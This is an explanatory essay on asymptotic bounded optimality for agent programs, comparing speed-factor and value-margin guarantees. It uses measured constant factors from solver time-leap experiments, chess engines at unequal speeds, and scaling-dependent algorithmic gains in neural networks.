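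A fixed η also fails when values shrink as tasks become more complex. If a sorted list earns 1/(1 + t) after t steps, no program earns as much as 0.01 on long lists. With η = 0.01, a program that never sorts would therefore pass for all large n. A rule that each program must earn, for example, 90% of its best rival's value would exclude that program, but percentages make sense only if the utility scale has a natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would change X's 0 against 1 into 100 against 101, and X would pass the 90% test.

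### Limiting both speed and value

Phillips and colleagues use a guarantee with two numbers, which they call an s-speed ρ-approximation. It means that an algorithm on machines s times as fast has at most ρ times the best possible cost on the original machines. For agents with a fixed utility scale, the corresponding condition is

V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l', M, **E**) − η

X satisfies the condition with k = 1.01 and η = 0, and Y satisfies it with k = 1 and η = 0.01. Y therefore qualifies even if no faster machine would make it perfect.

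Such guarantees can be chained. Suppose l comes within η1 of l' when l runs on a machine k1 times as fast as the one running l', and l' comes within η2 of every rival on M when l' runs on a machine k2 times as fast as M. If the first guarantee also holds when l' runs on k2M, then l comes within η1 + η2 of every rival on M when l runs on a machine k1 × k2 times as fast as M. A designer can therefore replace l' with l and still bound the total loss in performance.

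But comparing k and η does not always show which program is preferable, since X has the better η and Y the better k. A designer who knows only that a program satisfies the condition with k = 1.01 and η = 0.01 can't tell whether it will score 0.99 or 0 on M. To rule out a score of 0, the designer needs a separate guarantee with k = 1.

Researchers who work with two measures often prove which pairs of values are possible. Li and colleagues do this for schedulers that receive predictions of job lengths. If a scheduler must keep the total completion time within a factor 1 + λ of the best when the predictions are right, then for large numbers of jobs its worst-case factor is at least 1/√λ. With λ = 0.01, the worst-case factor is at least 10, and their method guarantees about 10.6. A designer can then see how much improving one measure worsens the other. No comparable limits are known for k and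 η over all agent programs.

### The whole curve

Reporting a program's value at every speed is the most informative alternative. On a graph of value against speed, η is the vertical distance between two curves and k is the horizontal distance. Roughgarden uses a similar graph, of cost against resources, to explain that a small horizontal distance can go with a large vertical one where the curves are steep.

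The following values are for the ten-second deadline.

| Speed, relative to M | Program X | Program Y | Best program on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Of the three, only Y scores above zero at half speed. Neither k nor η shows this advantage when calculated for M alone. A designer who does not yet know which machine the agent will run on can also use the curve to average the values over the likely speeds.

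Unlike ABO, the curve does not provide a simple verdict. Curves can cross, as those of X and Y do, so the best program may depend on which machine the designer chooses. A curve for one kind of task may not describe another, and measurements at a few speeds could miss a jump between them. A program's curve alone also does not show how far it is from the best possible curve, because that comparison would require a bounded-optimal program for every speed.

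Russell and Subramanian hoped to extend ABO into a utility-based counterpart of big-O notation that would also describe suboptimal designs. Describing how k and η change with n could serve this purpose. For example, a program that needs a speed factor growing like log n is not ABO, but it is much closer than one whose factor grows like n. These descriptions would not be enough for a contest, where the result also depends on the opponent's speed. The designer needs the win rate for each pair of speeds, and a single curve shows it only for an opponent whose machine never changes.

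## Constant factors measured in solvers, game programs and learning systems

Russell and Norvig give a practical reason in their textbook not to worry about the speed factor k. Machines get faster by a constant factor in a fixed time anyway, so a designer who has an ABO program can wait for the machine kM and would gain little from a huge effort to find a bounded-optimal program. Russell and Subramanian did not use this argument when they defined ABO in 1995, and asked only that k not be enormous.

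The length of the wait depends on how quickly machines improve, and published figures differ:

- Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put Moore's law at a factor of 32 per decade, which means that speed doubles every 2 years.
- Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the same optimization software on an old Pentium III and a modern desktop processor. The newer one was about 20 times as fast after two decades, a doubling every 4.6 years.
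- hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared good processors that cost less than $1,000. The one from 2021 examined about 8 times as many chess positions per second as the one from 2013, a doubling every 2.7 years.

| Doubling time | Wait for k = 4 | Wait for k = 100 | Wait for k = 10^50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 13 years | 332 years |
| 2.7 years | 5 years | 18 years | 443 years |
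| 4.6 years | 9 years | 31 years | about 770 years |

The first factor comes from the doubling construction, the second from spending 99% of the time on learning, and the third from the chess program that eventually finds the right move.

The slowest doubling time is the most relevant to a program that must do its steps one after another, because Koch and colleagues timed a single stream of instructions. The chess figure includes the benefit of extra processor cores, which existing programs rarely get without a redesign. Even the factor of 20 assumes an otherwise idle computer. In one test by Koch and colleagues, keeping all the cores busy halved the speed of the timed program. They also wrote that hardware gains had mostly ended for this kind of software.

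Competitors also get faster machines during the wait for better hardware. If speed doubles every two years and, at every speed, a program needs a machine four times as fast (k = 4) to match the best program, it always does at least as well as the best program did four years earlier, but it may stay four years behind forever. That lag may be acceptable for a mail sorter, but not for a trading program that has to beat its competitors.

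### An algorithm for numbers nobody can write down

The other constant in the worst-case definition, n0, can be far larger than any k in the table. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that takes on the order of n log n steps to multiply two n-bit numbers. For very large numbers, programmers use a method that Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published in 1971, which takes on the order of n log n log log n steps. So the new method is faster by a factor that grows without limit as n increases.

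But the proof covers only numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits, a bit count that itself has about 2 × 10^38 digits. For smaller inputs, the method calls an older one. Harvey and van der Hoeven wanted a simple proof and did not try to make the method practical, so a more careful analysis could lower the threshold. But even if the new method's hidden constant were as small as the old one's, it would be only about five times as fast for numbers of a trillion bits, because log log n is then about 5.3 (with logarithms to base 2).

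If the value of an answer keeps falling with time, Theorem 8 implies that the method programmers use is not ABO, because no constant k makes up for a factor of log log n on all large inputs. This argument does not rule out the new method, although nobody will ever have an input large enough for it to be faster.

Linear programming is an example with a longer practical record. The ellipsoid method solves linear programs in at most polynomially many steps, whereas common forms of the simplex method need exponentially many on some specially constructed problems. Yet *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation of the ellipsoid method has ever performed satisfactorily, despite serious attempts. Researchers gave up the polynomial guarantee, switched to a version of the simplex method, and solved industrial problems of practical size. A large constant only partly explains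 this result. The simplex method also rarely meets its worst cases, which are the only cases that count under worst-case ABO.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the argument from complexity theory that steeply growing running times will keep AI systems weak. It argues that this reasoning ignores constant factors, additional resources, and the large effects a small advantage in intelligence can have.

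### Old solvers on a new computer

One experiment comes close to testing the ABO inequality directly. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old SAT solvers on a Xeon computer from 2019 and new solvers on a Pentium III from 1999. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

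| Solver | Year | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

Let M be the 1999 computer, kM the 2019 one, and the value of a program the number of formulas it solves. The old solver siege on kM solves 93 formulas, more than MapleSat19 on M, which solves 77, but fewer than the other two new solvers on M. If a designer could choose the best of the three solvers in each group for each formula, the old group on kM and the new group on M would both solve 124, so by this measure the faster hardware just made up for twenty years of software improvements.

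Fichte and colleagues do not give a value for k. The two processors' clock rates differ by a factor of 6.4, and the real difference in speed is larger because the newer processor does more in each clock cycle. The solvers benefit very unequally. On the new computer, siege solves 56 more formulas and Grasp only 3 more, so Grasp would probably need an enormous further speed-up to reach the 106 that Glucose solves on M.

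The results are also relevant to the hope that good designs will stay good over fairly wide changes in machine speed. MapleSat19 solves the most formulas on the new computer, but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that its advanced data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware are the cause.

A faster computer can matter more than a better method. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that Donald Knuth wrote, which removes most differences in programming skill. His solver for the method of the early 1990s, which backtracks at each dead end, solved 45 formulas on the new computer when a second program simplified them first. His solver for the later method, which also learns a new rule from each dead end, solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one, or 104 with simplification.

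Yet theorists already knew that the later method can be much faster than the earlier one on some formulas, and a test on 200 formulas could not have established or refuted this. Fichte and colleagues chose formulas within reach of both old solvers and old hardware. This made the comparison possible but excluded the large inputs that determine whether a program is ABO.

### How the time limit changes the factor

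Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers for linear programming and for mixed-integer programming, where some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. They ran several commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and, for each problem, compared the fastest from each period. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were on average about 9 times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs. Hardware improving at the rate they measured would take about 15 years to make the old solvers 9 times as fast and 26 years to make them 50 times as fast.

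These averages omit most of the progress. The newest collection of 240 mixed-integer problems includes 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took 104 seconds on these. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a factor of about 830, but this is a lower bound, since nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. Koch and colleagues consider it misleading to report this factor as a speed-up.

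Such figures depend heavily on the experimenter's choices, even when the programs and problems are the same. If each unsolved problem counts as having taken exactly the time limit, the new solvers are 37 times as fast with a limit of one hour and 335 times as fast with a limit of 24 hours. Some researchers count an unsolved problem as a hundred times the limit, which raises the 24-hour factor to 8,125.

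A moderately faster machine would probably also not have helped the old solvers solve many more problems. Only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, so with a two-hour limit, a machine 12 times as fast would add only those 14. Koch and colleagues conclude that faster computation alone does little to make new problems solvable, and that better algorithms are needed.

For linear programs, by contrast, the old solvers eventually finished every test problem that the new ones could, given enough time and memory, so some finite factor in machine speed is enough for the whole test. But memory can be a serious limit. In 2008 researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, more than most computers had. The following year Christian Bliek solved it in 139 days by keeping part of the data on disk. A later computer with plenty of memory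 and 88 cores, running modern software, took 16.5 hours.

Some earlier studies of the solver CPLEX, summarized by Koch and colleagues, suggest that the factor by which newer versions are faster grows with problem difficulty. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became 12 times as fast on mixed-integer problems on average, but 528 times as fast on those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Choosing problems because the old version was slow on them exaggerates the gain, since it will have been slow on some of them by chance. Comparing problems by size avoids most of this bias. From 1997 to 2001, CPLEX became 2.3 times as fast on linear programs on average, but over 20 times as fast on those with more than 500,000 rows. If this factor kept rising with size without limit, the old version would not be ABO, but it could level off at sizes larger than those tested.

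Averages can also hide large differences between solvers on individual problems. When an earlier collection of test problems came out in 2010, the three main commercial solvers had about the same average time, but their times on a single problem could differ by a factor of 1,000. A designer who cares about average time could choose any of the three, but one who must solve a particular problem by a deadline may need a machine 1,000 times as fast if they choose the wrong solver.

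Who designs the test also matters. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes an older comparison in which solvers improved faster than Moore's law for 21 years. The chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed that benchmark and analysed the results. Koch and colleagues concede a similar problem in their own study, where the makers of new solvers had tuned them on some of the test problems.

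Solvers have continued to improve. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, several from companies that entered the market in 2019 or later now rank among the best in standard benchmarks. Because a program's rivals include those that nobody has written yet, a test against the best existing solver can give only a lower bound on k.

### Chess programs at unequal speeds

Two chess programs can be compared by giving one more computing than the other until they are equally strong. In one such test, hippke used versions 3 and 13 of Stockfish, a leading chess program, which were released about eight years apart. Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match version 13. Hardware had improved by a factor of 8 in that time, which made up about half of the difference in playing strength. At that rate, hardware would take about 13 years to improve by a factor of 32.

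Rebel 6, a chess program from the 1990s, had to examine 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 13 to play about as well (16 million compared with 20,000). On the laptop hippke used, this took Rebel 21 seconds per move and Stockfish 0.026 seconds.

On equal modern hardware, Rebel won none of 1,911 games and drew 18. This corresponds to a difference of 941 points on the Elo rating scale, where a player who is 200 points ahead scores about 76%. hippke estimated that moving Rebel from a mid-1990s computer to a modern one, about 200 times as fast, added only 274 points.

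The ratings imply that k depends heavily on the speed of the rival's machine. If a factor of 200 adds 274 points, each doubling adds about 36, and Rebel would need about 26 more doublings to gain 941 points. That is a factor of about 80 million, which would take 70 years at hippke's rate of hardware progress. When Stockfish was limited to 20,000 positions per move, a factor of 800 was enough. The 80 million figure is a rough extrapolation from ratings on different lists, and could well be too low, because each doubling adds fewer points than the last.

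Every chess program satisfies worst-case ABO because the board has a fixed size, so these experiments can't test it. They are more informative about the average-case version, where the useful question is how large k has to be. But each measured factor applies to one opponent at one time limit. hippke tested the two versions of Stockfish in games of 30 seconds or less per player, and checked the result at a slower pace with only ten games.

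*Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke's earlier post on the subject, asks whether other tasks would show a similar gap of two to three orders of magnitude between old and new software. It also points out that some machines are too small for a task however good the algorithm, as an Atari would be for running a self-driving car.

### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers often measure progress in neural networks by how much less computing is needed to train a network to a given level of performance. In image recognition, the computing needed to match a 2012 network fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, according to a 2020 study. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Each figure is a single multiplier, as if a better algorithm saved the same proportion of computing at every scale.

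Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption using the compute-equivalent gain, f(C), which is the factor by which a new algorithm reduces the computing needed to match an old algorithm that uses an amount C. This factor may stay constant or increase as C grows.

The difference comes from the exponents in scaling laws, which describe how a network's prediction error falls with the computing used to train it. Suppose the error has a floor that no algorithm can get below. Above that floor, the old algorithm's error is a × C^(−α) and the new one's is b × C^(−β). Setting the two errors equal gives

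f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant for all values of C. If β is 1.5 times α, the gain grows with the cube root of C, so a thousand times as much computing makes the gain ten times as large.

An asymptotic comparison ranks a new algorithm above an old one only if its gain grows with the size of the training run. A constant gain of 10 is not enough, because the old algorithm on a machine ten times as fast matches the new one at every scale. If the gain keeps growing, no constant speedup k lets the old algorithm keep up at every scale.

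Gundlach and colleagues found both kinds. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with and without several refinements introduced since 2017. The refined and unrefined versions had almost the same exponent. Most of the individual changes they tested saved less than a factor of 2.

If the separately measured gains multiplied, including the gain from switching to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, they would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 21.7. A small Transformer with all the changes reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 compared with the LSTM. A designer who multiplies the speed factors of separate parts may therefore overestimate the factor for the whole program.

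By contrast, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. It was a factor of 7.9 at a fairly high level of error, 29 at a lower one, and about 77 at the scale of training runs in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in computing used for notable models at 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, which implies that it grows roughly with the cube root of computing. When the same series of models, each with one later improvement, is measured against an ordinary Transformer, the gain is a constant factor of 2.

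An LSTM fails the asymptotic standard only if the training budget grows as tasks become more complex. At any fixed budget, a finite speed factor k is enough for it to match the other type of network, such as 77 at the 2017 scale. A growing k need not mean a growing loss of value. If both types of network approach the same error floor, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the LSTM would need an ever larger k to catch up, but the difference between their errors would eventually shrink toward zero.

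These results depend on the curves continuing beyond the sizes tested. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about a million times the computing at which their fitted range begins. They estimated a factor of 3,360, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from changes whose gains grow with scale. They acknowledge that the exact multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning.

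One of their own examples shows that results from a limited range of scales can mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing training computation between a larger network and more text. A 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, gives a larger share to text. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the older one wastes more and more computation at larger scales. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the networks used in the 2020 work.

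A gain can also grow for a long time and then stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) builds on the work of Gundlach and colleagues with a deliberately extreme model, in which an index of AI capabilities equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the amount of training compute. A better algorithm helps only once there is enough computing to use it. Compare algorithms with A = 10 and A = 100. Up to T = 10 they do equally well. Between 10 and 100 the better one pulls ahead, and beyond 100 its index stays exactly ten times as high. The weaker algorithm can match it at every scale with ten times the computing, so ABO would ignore the difference. An experimenter who stopped at T = 100 would have seen the advantage grow steadily and might have expected it to continue.

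*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) instead treats growing gains as a change in the exponent, as in the formula for f(C). It uses a single rate of algorithmic progress to study whether developers with small budgets can catch up with the largest ones. According to the paper, letting the exponent change would not alter its results. Secrecy might matter more, because improvements that leading companies keep to themselves do not help anyone else.

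It is still uncertain why large gains have appeared mainly at large scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scales because their budgets were growing. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that, in software generally, people may already have known algorithms with better asymptotic efficiency but high overhead, and adopted them once hardware was fast enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for someone who still trains at the scale of 10^16 arithmetic operations, a decade of better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from hardware.
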